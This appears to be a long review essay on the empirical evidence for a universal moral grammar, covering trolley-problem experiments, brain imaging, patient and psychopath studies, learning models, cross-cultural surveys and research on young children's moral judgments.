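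Fitzpatrick argues that critics such as Waldmann and his colleagues were equally vague about intention, so their results may contradict only one version of double effect. He distinguishes three versions that make different predictions, and thinks the data favour one based on the work of the philosopher Warren Quinn. For Quinn, what matters is whether the agent deliberately involves the victim in something in order to achieve his goal through that involvement. Frank does this whether or not he intends harm, but Denise doesn't.

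### Intention beyond the trolley cases

Intention also matters to people's moral judgments outside trolley cases. May describes a 2007 experiment by Young and her colleagues that used a story about a woman named Grace, who puts white powder in a friend's coffee. The experimenters varied whether Grace believed the powder was sugar or poison, and which it really was. People generally condemned her if she believed it was poison, even when it was sugar and the friend was fine. If she believed it was sugar, they generally thought she had done nothing wrong, even when the friend died.

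Intention seems to matter less in some other areas of morality. For example, people tend to condemn incest even when the couple don't know they are related. A study by Kupfer and colleagues failed to find this difference between moral domains. *Reexamining different roles of intent across moral domains* (2026), a close replication, reports a small but significant effect when the stories are carefully matched. The earlier null result also became significant under a statistical model suited to ordered ratings, which doesn't assume that the step from 1 to 2 on a scale is the same size as the step from 4 to 5.

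That correction could matter for trolley studies, where researchers often average ratings and sometimes report no difference. The result also bears on how much a moral grammar should contain, because Mikhail's main prohibitions concern battery and homicide, and a rule about incest that depends less on what people intended would need a different form.

In experiments by Theresa Lopez and her colleagues, which May also describes, participants tended to think that you shouldn't break a promise so that other people can keep more of theirs. They did think you should break one of your promises if that was the only way to keep several others you had made. Here too the verdict depends on more than the total number of broken promises, but nobody gets hurt and the difference between means and side effects doesn't explain it.

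### Where the sensitivity comes from

Two matched stories can show that a feature changes people's verdicts, but not that the mind has a moral rule about that feature. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the distinctions between action and omission and between means and side effect also affect nonmoral judgments, and gave evidence that they influence moral verdicts through those judgments. According to May, people see someone who acts as more of a cause of the outcome than someone who stands by, and see harm as more intentional when it is a means. A short moral rule against intentionally causing harm could then produce both patterns, relying mostly on a general understanding of causes and goals.

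This supports the generative claim, since the verdicts depend on separable parts of an act across many stories. It also supports Prinz's suspicion that much of the machinery isn't specifically moral. None of these experiments varied what the participants had inherited or learned. Participants in the 2006 study were 37 years old on average and had spent most of their lives hearing people excuse harm by saying they didn't mean it.

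## Brain imaging and patients

Joshua Greene explains the usual verdicts on trolley cases without a moral grammar. On his view, people reject pushing a man to his death in Footbridge because the thought of it sets off a strong emotional response. He holds that the thought of throwing a switch in Bystander sets off a much weaker response, or none, so people can judge that case by the number of lives saved.

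Greene developed this idea into a dual-process theory of moral judgment. Automatic emotional responses produce what he calls characteristically deontological judgments, such as that it is wrong to kill one person to save several. Controlled reasoning produces characteristically utilitarian judgments, such as that the killing is acceptable because it saves more lives. If he is right, the principle of double effect may describe some of the judgments people make, but it plays no part in producing them.

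### Personal and impersonal harm

Greene (2001), in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, tested the idea with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. Two groups of nine undergraduates each judged 60 dilemmas in a scanner. The signal is too noisy for a comparison of just two stories, so Greene's team needed a set of dilemmas like Footbridge and another like Bystander, and had to guess which features mattered. They classed a moral dilemma as personal if the proposed act

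1. could reasonably be expected to cause serious bodily harm
2. to a particular person or to members of a particular group,
3. and did not do so by deflecting an existing threat onto someone else.

The personal dilemmas included throwing people off a sinking lifeboat, and the impersonal ones included keeping the money from a lost wallet. Dilemmas in a third set, such as whether to take a bus or a train, had no moral content.

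Personal dilemmas produced more activity in areas that earlier studies had associated with emotion, and less in some areas associated with working memory. But most brain areas have many functions, so extra activity in one is weak evidence of a feeling. In a small follow-up, five participants named the colours of emotional words, many of them from the dilemmas, and the supposed emotion areas showed no significant response. Greene took this to mean that the effect of the dilemmas was not just a reaction to upsetting words. That is a fair reading, but the result also leaves some doubt about what the activity means. A scan also cannot show whether an emotion caused a verdict or followed it.

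Response times seemed to show that the emotional reaction came before the judgment. If people feel an urge to say no to a personal harm, those who say yes have to overcome it, which should slow them down. They were slower, and there was no such difference for the other two sets.

McGuire, Langdon and colleagues (2009), in *A reanalysis of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research*, found that this result was an artifact. Several of the personal dilemmas proposed a harm with no compelling purpose, and people rejected those quickly, which lowered the average time for saying no. In dilemmas with a real conflict between saving lives and doing harm, people took no longer to say yes than to say no. Greene (2009), in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, accepted the correction and called it "an excellent piece of scientific detective-work".

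He relies instead on later studies, especially a 2008 experiment in which people judged dilemmas while doing a second mental task. The extra load slowed their utilitarian judgments but not their deontological ones. This is decent evidence that controlled thought contributes to utilitarian judgments. It doesn't show that emotion produces deontological judgments, because an unconscious moral grammar would also work automatically, and a second task wouldn't slow it either.

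### What sets off the emotion

Mikhail objects that Greene's definition of personal harm misclassifies cases. In one of Mikhail's own trolley cases, Walter brings down a footbridge with a man on it, which is a personal harm by all three of Greene's criteria. In another, Ned's act is not a personal harm because he only diverts an existing threat, yet more people approved of Walter's act than of Ned's.

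Greene had called the definition a "first cut", and in his reply to McGuire and colleagues he says the dual-process theory could be right even if the definition is completely wrong. He adds that the definition could also be right and the theory wrong. A single system could weight and combine his three criteria and a utilitarian principle to produce the judgments he attributes to two systems. That system would be a finite set of rules applied to the features of an act, so it would satisfy the generative claim.

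Mikhail also makes the familiar objection that an emotion needs some prior analysis of the act to trigger it. Greene says that something about the act in Footbridge triggers the emotional response but leaves open what. Emotion and grammar could therefore be successive stages of one process.

But the first stage might be much simpler than Mikhail's act tree. An alarm that responds to one person using muscular force on another has to detect an agent, a victim and a shove, but it doesn't have to distinguish means from side effects. So the objection shows that some analysis comes first, but not how complex that analysis is.

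### Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex

People who have lost much of their emotional response offer a better test of cause and effect than scans do. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (2007), Koenigs, Young and colleagues, including Hauser and Cushman, studied six patients with damage on both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes that is necessary for normal social emotions. All six had weak bodily responses to disturbing pictures. According to their families and clinical interviews, five had severely reduced empathy, embarrassment and guilt, and the sixth was only somewhat less affected. Their general intelligence was largely intact, with IQ scores from 84 to 143.

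The patients, twelve healthy people, and twelve people with damage elsewhere in the brain responded to 50 scenarios. The researchers divided the personal dilemmas into low-conflict and high-conflict ones according to how much the comparison groups agreed about them. One low-conflict dilemma involves abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, while a high-conflict one involves smothering a baby to save several people.

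| Scenarios | Number | Patients' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Non-moral | 18 | no significant difference |
| Impersonal moral | 11 | no significant difference |
| Personal, low-conflict | 8 | rejected every act, like the comparison groups |
| Personal, high-conflict | 13 | approved more often in all 13 |

For the high-conflict dilemmas, the patients' odds of approving were 4.7 times those of the healthy group. If half of the healthy participants approved of an act, that ratio would mean about 82% of patients did. In his reply to McGuire and colleagues, Greene describes this as roughly five times more utilitarian judgments, which confuses odds with the number of judgments.

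In line with his theory, Greene argues that without the emotional alarm, the patients decide by counting lives, and that they refuse to do harm, like everyone else, when counting lives gives no reason for it. Hauser stressed what the patients had kept, telling The Psychologist that the selectiveness of the deficit was "absolutely astonishing" because a whole set of moral abilities had survived.

The result counts against the strong form of universal moral grammar, which predicts that people without normal emotions would still make normal judgments. If the patients had an intact moral grammar that included double effect, they should have rejected pushing the man in Footbridge as often as anyone. A defender could reply that the patients were asked "Would you…?" and not whether the act was permissible, so the damage may have changed what they were willing to do without changing their moral knowledge.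 That is possible, but then their normal answers to the other scenarios aren't evidence of intact moral knowledge either.

The low-conflict dilemmas are also an easy test. A person can answer the one about abandoning a baby correctly by remembering a rule against it, with or without an act tree. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients fell back on explicit norms about maximising welfare and not harming others, which conflict only in the hard cases.

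Later research makes the damage look less selective. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, a review of patient studies, people with ventromedial prefrontal damage tend to judge by outcomes and neglect intentions, whether someone tries to do harm and fails or does harm by accident. This complicates both Mikhail's and Greene's accounts. Intentions are central to Mikhail's structural descriptions, so the damage may impair the analysis of the act as well as the feeling that follows. If so, Greene can't attribute the whole change in verdicts to missing emotion.

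Patients with ventromedial damage also reject unfair offers more often than other people in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. *The role of social cognition in decision making* concludes that altered emotional responsiveness can't be a simple explanation of both this finding and the previous one. Koenigs and colleagues reply that the patients have little concern for strangers in a story but control their own anger badly when someone provokes them. This seems plausible, though it means that the damage removed only some emotions.

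Other evidence does connect bodily arousal with moral verdicts. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* describes work by Moretto and colleagues on skin conductance, a measure of sweating that rises with arousal. Healthy people with stronger responses to the dilemmas were less inclined to endorse harm, and patients with ventromedial damage showed no such response before endorsing it. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) reports the opposite pattern in people with damage to the hippocampus, which is important for memory and for imagining scenes. They were less likely than the comparison group to approve of sacrificing one person, and their arousal was higher.

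### Psychopaths

Psychopaths often lack guilt and empathy and do a lot of harm. Some psychologists have argued that they don't grasp moral wrongness at all, because in earlier studies they tended to treat wearing pyjamas to a restaurant as no more permissible than hitting the waiter.

In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) gave 21 of the dilemmas from Greene's research to 14 psychopathic offenders at a Dutch forensic centre, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men. Unlike the others, the psychopaths showed no significant rise in the stress hormone cortisol during a stressful test. Yet all three groups approved of impersonal harms more than personal ones, and the groups' answers did not differ significantly. Cima and colleagues concluded that normal emotion is not necessary for judging moral dilemmas.

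The sample is too small for that conclusion. By a standard power calculation, groups of 14 and 35 have an 80% chance of revealing a difference only if it is very large, at least about 0.9 standard deviations. The averages also differed in the direction Greene would predict. In eight of the eleven personal dilemmas where the harm benefited others, psychopaths approved more than both other groups, and in four of them the gap was between 20 and 40 percentage points.

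Results since then have been mixed. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) noted that direct tests of psychopaths' explicit moral judgments had not found consistent deficits, but other studies have found a utilitarian bias. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* distinguishes what people would do from what they think is right, which many experiments fail to do, and reports that high levels of psychopathic traits affect only the former. Cima and colleagues, however, had asked people what they would do and found no difference. *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites a meta-analysis by Marshall and colleagues that found only a small relationship between psychopathic traits and unusual moral judgments.

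Even normal answers wouldn't prove that psychopaths make moral judgments in the ordinary sense. Someone can accurately report what other people condemn without condemning it themselves, as an atheist can report what counts as a sin. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study that asked some American online workers whether they personally found an act acceptable and others whether society would. Psychopathic traits seemed to be related both to people's own standards and to their understanding of society's. *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* concludes that there isn't enough data to infer that such offenders cannot know what is morally wrong.

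### Aversion learned from experience

In 2013 Cushman proposed an explanation that replaces both the moral grammar and the unexplained alarm with ordinary reinforcement learning, in *Action, Outcome, and Value*. Animals and people choose actions in two ways. They can plan, by predicting what each action would lead to and comparing the outcomes. They can also rely on a value that an action has picked up from its past results, without predicting anything. A simple rule for updating such a value V after a result r is

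V_new = V_old + α(r − V_old),

where α, between 0 and 1, is the speed of learning.

Suppose a child starts with no feeling about pushing people, so its learned value, V, is 0. Each push leads to tears and a scolding, which together are worth −8. If the learning rate, α, is 0.5, V falls to −4 after the first push, −6 after the second and −7 after the third. Throwing switches has rarely hurt anybody, so its value stays near 0. When she considers the trolley cases years later, planning assigns +4 to both acts because five people live and one dies. Adding the learned values gives −3 for the push and about +4 for the switch, which matches the usual verdicts that pushing is wrong and throwing the switch is permissible.

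The same sums give the patients' answers. If brain damage shrinks the learned value of pushing from −7 to −1, the total for pushing becomes +3 and they approve. The planner's value for abandoning a baby for convenience is already negative, so they still reject it.

Harm used as a means is harder to explain this way when there is no physical contact. Cushman suggests that people also learn values for the steps in a plan. Someone who needs a man's body to stop a train has to make the train hitting him a subgoal, and may have learned to find such subgoals aversive. Harm that is only a side effect is never a subgoal, so it would not trigger this aversion. But this explanation assumes that the learner represents means and ends in much the same way as Mikhail's tree. Researchers still disagree about whether people then judge the act by applying a rule to that representation or by a learned value,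 and about where the rule or value comes from.

Experiments could distinguish learned values from a moral grammar. A learned value should persist when the person knows that the act is harmless. In a 2012 experiment by Cushman and others, people who pretended to hurt an experimenter, for example by hitting a fake leg with a hammer, showed stronger bodily signs of stress than people who only watched. Mikhail could accept this result, because people can feel uneasy about an act without judging it wrong, so their verdicts would be a better measure. Participants might spend an hour playing a game in which pulling a red lever always hurts somebody, and then judge a version of Bystander with a red lever. If they condemned pulling it, even though they knew that this lever only diverts the train, that would favour learned values, because the game would not have changed the act tree. Participants could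 also judge an entirely unfamiliar way of using someone as a means. People with a moral grammar should judge it forbidden at once, while a learner without values for subgoals would have no aversion to it yet.

### Judging new cases without normal feeling

In the patient study, six people with badly impaired social emotions read dozens of scenarios, most of them presumably new to them. Their answers matched other people's on 19 of the 32 moral scenarios, and on the other 13 they shifted in one direction rather than becoming random. The ability to apply moral concepts to unfamiliar acts can therefore persist when those emotions are weak, although the resulting judgments sometimes differ from the usual ones.

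All six patients suffered their brain damage as adults. As far as anyone knows, they had grown up with normal emotions, and they may have needed those emotions to learn the norms they could still apply. Their results therefore don't show that someone who lacked normal emotions from birth would learn the same norms in the same way.

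## Surveys across cultures

People in different countries grow up with different laws, religions and ideas about family. If they still draw the same distinctions between moral dilemmas, local teaching is a poor explanation for their agreement. Supporters of universal moral grammar have often treated such agreement as a sign of innateness, but *Are Trolley Dilemma Judgement Mechanisms Evolutionary Adaptations?* (Pourabdolrahim Seresht Ardebili, 2018) found that these supporters mostly leave the steps of the inference unstated.

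An innate moral faculty ought to be universal, because a complex trait built by natural selection usually spreads through the whole species. It is harder to defend the inference from universality to innateness, because many universal things are not innate. Prinz points out in *Is Morality Innate?* that most cultures have fire, weapons, clothing and marriage. Shared problems and similar minds are enough to explain these.

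Rules about harm could have arisen this way. Pourabdolrahim Seresht Ardebili notes that people can't easily obey a rule against harming others by accident. There are also many ways to attack someone, whereas failing to help does harm only when a person is in danger. Any society therefore has good reason to concentrate on deliberate, active harm. An innate aversion to such harm would have the same advantages, so we can't tell from the distinction's usefulness whether people inherit it or learn it.

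A universal can be innate without being specific to morality. Prinz notes that chinchillas, like people, hear human speech sounds as belonging to distinct categories, so this ability probably didn't evolve for language.

### Moral parameters

Universal moral grammar allows for parameters, so differences between cultures don't refute it. Prinz notes that if morality has parameters, anthropologists should find a fixed number of variations on the same basic rules.

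The usual candidate for a moral parameter is the group that a rule protects, such as one's family, one's tribe or everybody. Hauser also suggested in 2006 that all humans share a principle of fairness, which experience sets differently in each culture. But without a list of the possible settings, nearly any survey result would fit the theory. Six parameters with two settings each allow 64 different moralities, which is enough to give each of 42 countries its own.

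Linguists can test a parameter because one setting affects several features of a language. For example, the setting that puts Japanese verbs after their objects also puts the word for "in" after "Tokyo". Researchers could test a moral parameter in the same way if a society's judgments about one kind of case predicted its judgments about another.

Pourabdolrahim Seresht Ardebili adds the condition that experience must contain too little information to teach the rule by itself. Otherwise, there is no reason to say that experience merely selected a setting. If adults tell a child to divide sweets equally and she does so, she may simply have learned the rule from them.

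She also objects that parameters can't explain disagreement within a culture. If each culture sets the parameters, its members should mostly agree, as native speakers do about whether most sentences are grammatical. But participants in the 2007 web study split 56 to 44 over whether Ned may turn a train towards a man whose body will stop it. A defender could blame performance errors, but then almost half of all verdicts in cases like Ned's would be errors.

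### Forty-two countries

The largest survey used the Moral Machine, a website built to study the ethics of self-driving cars. The site also offered three traditional trolley cases: Bystander, Footbridge and a loop case like Ned's. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) analysed answers from 70,000 visitors, who used the site in ten languages between June 2017 and March 2019. Each visitor saw all three cases in random order and chose what a man in blue should do.

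On average across countries, 81% chose to sacrifice one person in Bystander, 72% in the loop case and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries. The earlier Many Labs 2 had found a similar but less consistent pattern in 19 countries. Approval was significantly higher for Bystander than for the loop case in 11 of them, and slightly but not significantly lower in two. Awad and colleagues conclude that basic cognitive processes explain the order better than cultural norms do.

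The order alone doesn't show that people everywhere use the principle of double effect. The loop case differs from Bystander both in its track and in making the death a means rather than a side effect. In the 2007 web study, about half of the drop in approval from Bystander to Ned's case also appeared in Oscar's, where the track loops back but the death is still a side effect. The Moral Machine had no case like Oscar's to separate the two differences.

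The drop from the loop case to Footbridge was about twice as large as the drop from Bystander to the loop case, and it varied more between countries. Awad and colleagues take this as evidence that culture strongly influences judgments about Footbridge. In 2022 Bence Bago and colleagues published a 45-country replication of Greene's experiments on personal force. Personal force made people less willing to accept a killing in the Western, Eastern and Southern groups of countries. Greene had also found that personal force matters when the agent uses the victim as a means. This finding was replicated in the Western group, but the evidence from the other two was inconclusive.

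Visitors to the Moral Machine were not typical of their countries. Awad and colleagues estimate that a third were young, college-educated men. The visitors also had more in common than human nature, since all of them used the internet and nearly all must have lived under legal systems that punish murder more severely than failure to rescue.

The 51% approval for Footbridge is also far above the 11% in the 2007 web study. Awad and colleagues mention evidence that younger generations find such sacrifices more acceptable, and suggest that other features of their sample may have contributed. The 2007 study also asked what was permissible, not what someone should do. The order of cases within one survey is therefore more informative than percentages compared across surveys.

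Countries differed considerably in how much sacrifice people accepted overall. Awad and colleagues link this to relational mobility, how easily people can form new relationships and leave old ones. Across the 23 countries with mobility data, people approved of sacrifice more where mobility was higher. The correlation was 0.67 for Bystander, 0.56 for the loop case and 0.64 for Footbridge, and the link remained after adjusting for individualism, wealth and religiosity. Asian countries accounted for most of the correlation.

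The proposed explanation is that people distrust those who would kill one person to save five, so someone who can't easily replace her friends has more to lose by endorsing the sacrifice. This is plausible, but Awad and colleagues concede that one could have predicted the opposite. Where friends are easy to replace, people must compete to be chosen, and might take more care to seem trustworthy. The evidence that people distrust those who endorse sacrifice also comes only from Western societies, where mobility is high.

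If people merely keep unpopular opinions to themselves, countries might differ in performance while sharing the same moral grammar. But Awad and colleagues think social pressure could also change what people believe, and even make some ideas unthinkable.

### Russia, China and the West

In 2012 Henrik Ahlenius and Torbjörn Tännsjö published a survey of about 3,000 people in the United States, Russia and China. Pourabdolrahim Seresht Ardebili gives the results, in which the remaining participants answered neither yes nor no:

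| Sacrifice the one? | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | 81% yes, 13% no | 63% yes, 20% no | 52% yes, 36% no |
| Loop case | 60% yes, 32% no | 54% yes, 23% no | 34% yes, 52% no |
| Footbridge | 39% yes, 56% no | 36% yes, 45% no | 22% yes, 68% no |

All three countries show the usual order, with approval highest in Bystander, lower in the loop case and lowest in Footbridge. Russians seem more reluctant than Americans to sacrifice anyone, but this is partly because more of them didn't choose an answer. Among those who did, Russians were less willing only in Bystander, where 76% approved, compared with 86% of Americans. In the loop case, 70% of Russians and 65% of Americans approved, and in Footbridge, 44% and 41% did.

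The Chinese figures are lower however one counts, but the method was different. Interviewers asked Americans and Russians by telephone what one should do, while Chinese participants judged on paper, with an interviewer at the table, whether the act was morally permissible. The interviewer's presence might explain their lower approval. The wording is unlikely to explain it, because an act can be permissible without being what one should do.

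A comparison with many more stories gives better evidence about the principles themselves. *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments* (Arutyunova, Alexandrov and Hauser, 2016) compared the answers of the 332 mostly Western participants in the 2006 web study with those of 327 Russians, who judged translations of the same 18 pairs of stories about action, intention and contact. Analysing men and women separately in each group gave 72 comparisons. All went in the predicted direction, and 58 were statistically significant.

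The size of the differences sometimes varied a lot between groups. In a pair of stories about a ship, Western women rated harm by omission 1.06 points more permissible than harm by action on the seven-point scale, while the difference for Russian women was 0.03 points. But in a pair about a pond, Russian women distinguished action from omission as sharply as Western women did. Translation may have changed the ship story, or the principle may depend on details that matter more to one group than the other.

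Western participants were also more accepting of sacrifice overall, by about 0.38 standard deviations. Arutyunova and colleagues report this difference in men but not in women. However, their test of whether the gap differed between the sexes was not significant, so the data don't establish that it did.

### Farming villages and the Yali

Web surveys miss people who can't read or have no internet access. For *Mayan morality*, Abarbanell and Hauser (2010) therefore presented dilemmas to a farming population in Mexico in the local language, Tseltal. Thirty rural adults rated the actions in the dilemmas on a scale from 1 (very impermissible) to 5 (very good).

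In one story, a truck is about to hit five men. A man by the road shouts a warning to the driver, who swerves and kills someone else. Participants gave this act an average rating of 4.07. In another version, the man calls "come here" to a person across the road, who walks into the truck's path and stops it with his body. The average rating fell to 1.90. It was not significantly lower, at 1.63, in a case that also involved physical contact. Using someone as a means therefore seemed to matter a great deal to these participants, and contact made little difference.

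That pattern would fit Mikhail's account better than Greene's, but the stories also differ in that the man who calls "come here" betrays someone who trusts him. In another pair of stories, about babies falling from a tree in front of stampeding peccaries, the gap was smaller, with 3.44 for side effect and 2.67 for means.

The rural Maya also made no significant distinction between harmful actions and harmful omissions in any of five pairs of stories. Younger, better-educated Maya who spent more time in cities did make the distinction, so Mayan culture as such is unlikely to be the reason. The Psychologist reports that Abarbanell and Hauser pointed to the "highly intertwined social relations and their associated obligations" of the rural community. Other research, which gives this explanation some support, found that people distinguish less between acting and failing to act when the story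 is about friends.

A moral grammar could accommodate this explanation. Many legal systems treat a parent who lets a child starve much like one who kills a child, because parents have a duty to feed their children. If villagers believe they have similar duties to all their neighbours, they could apply the same rule as city dwellers and reach a different verdict. But this makes the action principle harder to test, because researchers would first have to find out what people think they owe one another.

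Winking and Koster (2021), in *Small-scale utilitarianism*, tested adults in a Nicaraguan village of about 350 Mayangna and Miskito people, who grow most of their own food. They used the usual trolley stories and wrote others about a cattle stampede. In one, a man can close a gate and send the cattle towards one person instead of five. In another, he can stop the cattle by pushing someone into a gap in the fence. In the first study, 95 adults said whether they would act. In the second, 120 adults rated the act from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good).

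| | Switch or gate | Pushing a man |
|---|---|---|
| Trolley: would act | 94% | 78% |
| Stampede: would act | 94% | 62% |
| Trolley: average rating | 3.70 | 3.64 |
| Stampede: average rating | 3.68 | 3.44 |

All four differences go in the usual direction, but only the one between 94% and 62% was statistically significant. The trolley ratings fit universal moral grammar least well, because the theory was designed to explain the contrast between Bystander and Footbridge, and people in this village rated the two cases almost the same. The observed difference was 0.06 standard deviations, and the study had a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.6.

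Participants' comments suggest why they approved so readily. Many said that one death is better than five. One remarked that burying five people is a lot of work for the community, another that the Mayangna are few, and another that five deaths would leave many children abandoned. Winking and Koster also point to the villagers' familiarity with death. About 96 in every 1,000 children there die before age five, compared with 6.5 in the United States, and many older men have fought in a war.

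One reason for caution is that, among 47 people who took part in both rounds of the first study, the share who refused to act rose from 8.5% to 27.7%. Another is that the research assistant in the second study answered questions with neutral phrases such as "one would die" and avoided "killed". This wording was meant to prevent bias, but it may have obscured the difference between killing someone and letting people die, which is what makes the dilemmas hard.

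Like the rural Maya, the Mayangna and Miskito villagers didn't distinguish harmful actions from omissions. But in the cases that tested this distinction, the Maya tended to rate the two as equally bad, while the Mayangna and Miskito rated them as equally good. Living in a small, close-knit society evidently doesn't lead to one particular attitude towards sacrifice.

The Yali of Papua, Indonesia, are at the other extreme. According to Winking and Koster, a 2020 study by Piotr Sorokowski and colleagues found that the Yali chose to sacrifice one man to save five less often than any population tested before. The researchers attributed this mainly to fear that the victim's family would take revenge. A Yali man who refuses to act may therefore be thinking about consequences, even though his answer looks like obedience to a rule against killing.

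This is a serious problem for comparisons based on percentages. In Mikhail's terms, the Yali may build a larger act tree, with a branch that leads from the victim's death to further killings. They could then share every deontic rule with Americans and still give different answers. Cognition and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments* similarly argues that fuller knowledge of each society in another cross-cultural study of moral judgment would have raised doubts about whether the study's numbers were comparable.

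Even the importance of intention varies. Awad and colleagues note that in some small-scale societies people judge accidental wrongs as harshly as deliberate ones. Double effect would have little influence on verdicts in a society that ignored intentions.

### The argument from diversity

Trolley stories concern a narrow part of morality. Prinz considers the wider anthropological record, including norms about harm, sharing and incest, and argues that there are no obvious innate moral rules.

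Most cultures prohibit some harm, but they also permit a great deal. Among the Ilongot of the Philippines, a boy traditionally became a man by taking the head of an innocent person from the next village, and women cheered when he came home. Prinz concludes that the supposedly universal rule is only "avoid harm unless there is a reason for it". He calls this empty because any other verb could replace "harm".

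The last step goes too far, because a rule that makes harm require a justification has some content even if cultures disagree about what counts as a justification. People blame someone for hitting a stranger without a reason, but they don't usually blame someone for whistling without one. Still, the rule has much less content than Mikhail's rules.

The amount people share varies across cultures. Prinz reports that Western players of the ultimatum game offer the other person about 45% of the money on average. The Machiguenga of Peru, one of fifteen small-scale societies in one study, offered 26% on average and most often 15%. They farm small family plots and depend little on people outside the family, so Prinz thinks norms of sharing reflect how a society makes its living.

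A ban on incest seems the best candidate for an innate moral rule, since inbreeding harms children. But about a fifth of the world's couples are married cousins, and one large survey found explicit taboos against incest within the immediate family in only 44% of cultures. Prinz suggests that people have an innate tendency to avoid sex with close relatives, which some societies turn into a moral rule. Such a tendency need not be moral in itself, just as people avoid rotten food but don't feel guilty when they eat some by mistake. However, the lack of an explicit taboo is weak evidence against an innate moral attitude, because people might condemn incest without stating a rule against it.

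The usual reply to Prinz is that different rules can share a common structure. Arutyunova and colleagues compare morality with language, noting that all languages build sentences hierarchically but arrange the parts differently. A moral schema might be "don't harm x unless P", with each culture deciding who x includes and what counts as P. The Ilongot could then have the same schema as everyone else but exclude people in the next village from x. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* (Bentahila, Fontaine and Pennequin, 2021) describes a similar view, in which all cultures share concerns such as harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity but weight them differently.

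Prinz replies that these concerns may have developed from emotions that are not specifically moral. Disgust at rotting meat, for example, could become disapproval of certain foods or sexual acts once a society teaches its members to feel ashamed of them. He also thinks a very abstract universal explains little, because culture would have to supply nearly all the rules people follow.

The reply is more informative if the common structure rules something out. Some supporters of universal moral grammar predict that no natural morality will judge harm caused as a side effect to be worse than harm used as a means, or harmful omissions to be worse than harmful actions. None of these surveys found a society that clearly reverses either distinction, though some communities ignore the second. This is the best evidence the surveys offer for innate limits on morality. But a society more lenient towards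 deliberate killers than towards people who caused deaths while trying to help would be dangerous to live in, so such a morality would probably be rare even if people learned all their moral rules.

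## Studies of children and the poverty of the moral stimulus

A moral rule may be universal simply because every society teaches it, so supporters of universal moral grammar need evidence from children. Their main argument is that children end up knowing more about morality than their experience could have taught them. Chomsky argued this way about grammar, and linguists call it the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. The moral version runs roughly as follows:

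1. From an early age, children judge acts by a certain principle, such as the principle of double effect.
2. Nobody teaches them the principle, and the examples they come across fit simpler principles equally well.
3. General abilities, such as imitation and noticing patterns, would not lead a child from those examples to the right principle.
4. Children must therefore start out with something specific to morality that leads them to it.

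Dwyer's 1999 version of the argument is about the difference between moral rules and conventions. Kicking a stranger would be wrong even if the authorities allowed it, whereas wearing pyjamas to the office would be fine if the boss allowed it. As Prinz summarises her argument, children between the ages of two and three begin to draw this distinction. Their parents punish both kinds of offence and don't explain the difference. Parenting also varies a great deal around the world, yet children everywhere seem to end up with the same distinction.

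Mikhail wrote *The Poverty of the Moral Stimulus* (2008) in reply to the philosopher Chandra Sripada, who had criticised moral nativism. He objects that Sripada treats morality as a series of simple commands, such as "share your toys". Mikhail argues that even young children have something closer to a legal code, with abstract theories of crime, tort, contract and agency. He claims that neither explicit instruction nor any known process of imitation or socialisation can explain how they acquire it, and concludes that it may be innate.

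A legal code is harder to learn than a rule about toys. But this also makes the first premise harder to defend, because Mikhail has to show that children have the code before they have had many years to learn it.

### The same argument about syntax

In syntax, researchers can state the rival rules exactly. English speakers turn "The man is happy" into "Is the man happy?" A child might guess that the rule is to move the first "is" to the front, or to move the "is" of the main clause. Both rules work for short sentences. For "The man who is tall is happy", only the second gives the right question, "Is the man who is tall happy?" The first gives "Is the man who tall is happy?" Chomsky claimed that children hardly ever hear questions of the longer kind, yet don't make this mistake.

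Linguists can check such a claim by searching recordings of parents' speech. In 2002 Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz reviewed the best-known examples and were not convinced that the crucial sentences were missing. The lecture notes *Origins of Moral Psychology* quote their conclusion that the argument "still awaits even a single good supporting example". The notes recognise one good example since then, a 2003 experiment by Jeffrey Lidz and his colleagues. In it, 18-month-old infants heard a phrase such as "a yellow bottle" and then a question about "another one". They tended to look at a second yellow bottle, which suggests that they took "one" to stand for the whole phrase. Lidz's team argued that infants hear almost nothing that could teach them this. Other researchers disagreed, and Lidz and Waxman published a further reply in 2004.

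The argument is therefore disputed even in syntax, where researchers can describe the rule and the evidence for it precisely. A moral version would need a definite principle, its simpler rivals, and an estimate of how often children meet cases that distinguish them. Prinz thought Dwyer offered the kind of argument nativists should be constructing, but he knew of no moral inference that children make despite insufficient instruction.

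### Preschoolers and the trolley cases

Double effect is the obvious candidate for such an inference, since few adults can state it. Sandra Pellizzoni, Michael Siegal and Luca Surian ran three experiments with 207 children aged three to five and 28 adults for *The contact principle and utilitarian moral judgments in young children* (2010). Most of the children thought it right to hurt one person to save five, as long as the agent didn't have to touch the victim. They answered differently when the numbers were reversed. Bucciarelli (2015), in *Moral dilemmas in females*, reports that in the study's main comparison, 88% said it was right to pull a cord, as in Bystander, but only 25% said it was right to push a person, as in Footbridge.

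Bucciarelli suspects that the children were answering the question and ignoring the story. The experimenters asked whether Albert should "pull the cord or not pull the cord", and whether John should "push the person or not push him". A four-year-old who has lost track of the ropes and people may still know that pulling cords is harmless and that pushing people is naughty. Reversing the numbers partly addresses this objection, since children who ignored the story would not have cared how many people it put in danger. But a child could have followed the first story and still reacted to the word "push" in the second.

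Even if the children understood everything, their answers don't show that they used the principle of double effect, because a simple dislike of pushing would produce the same answers.

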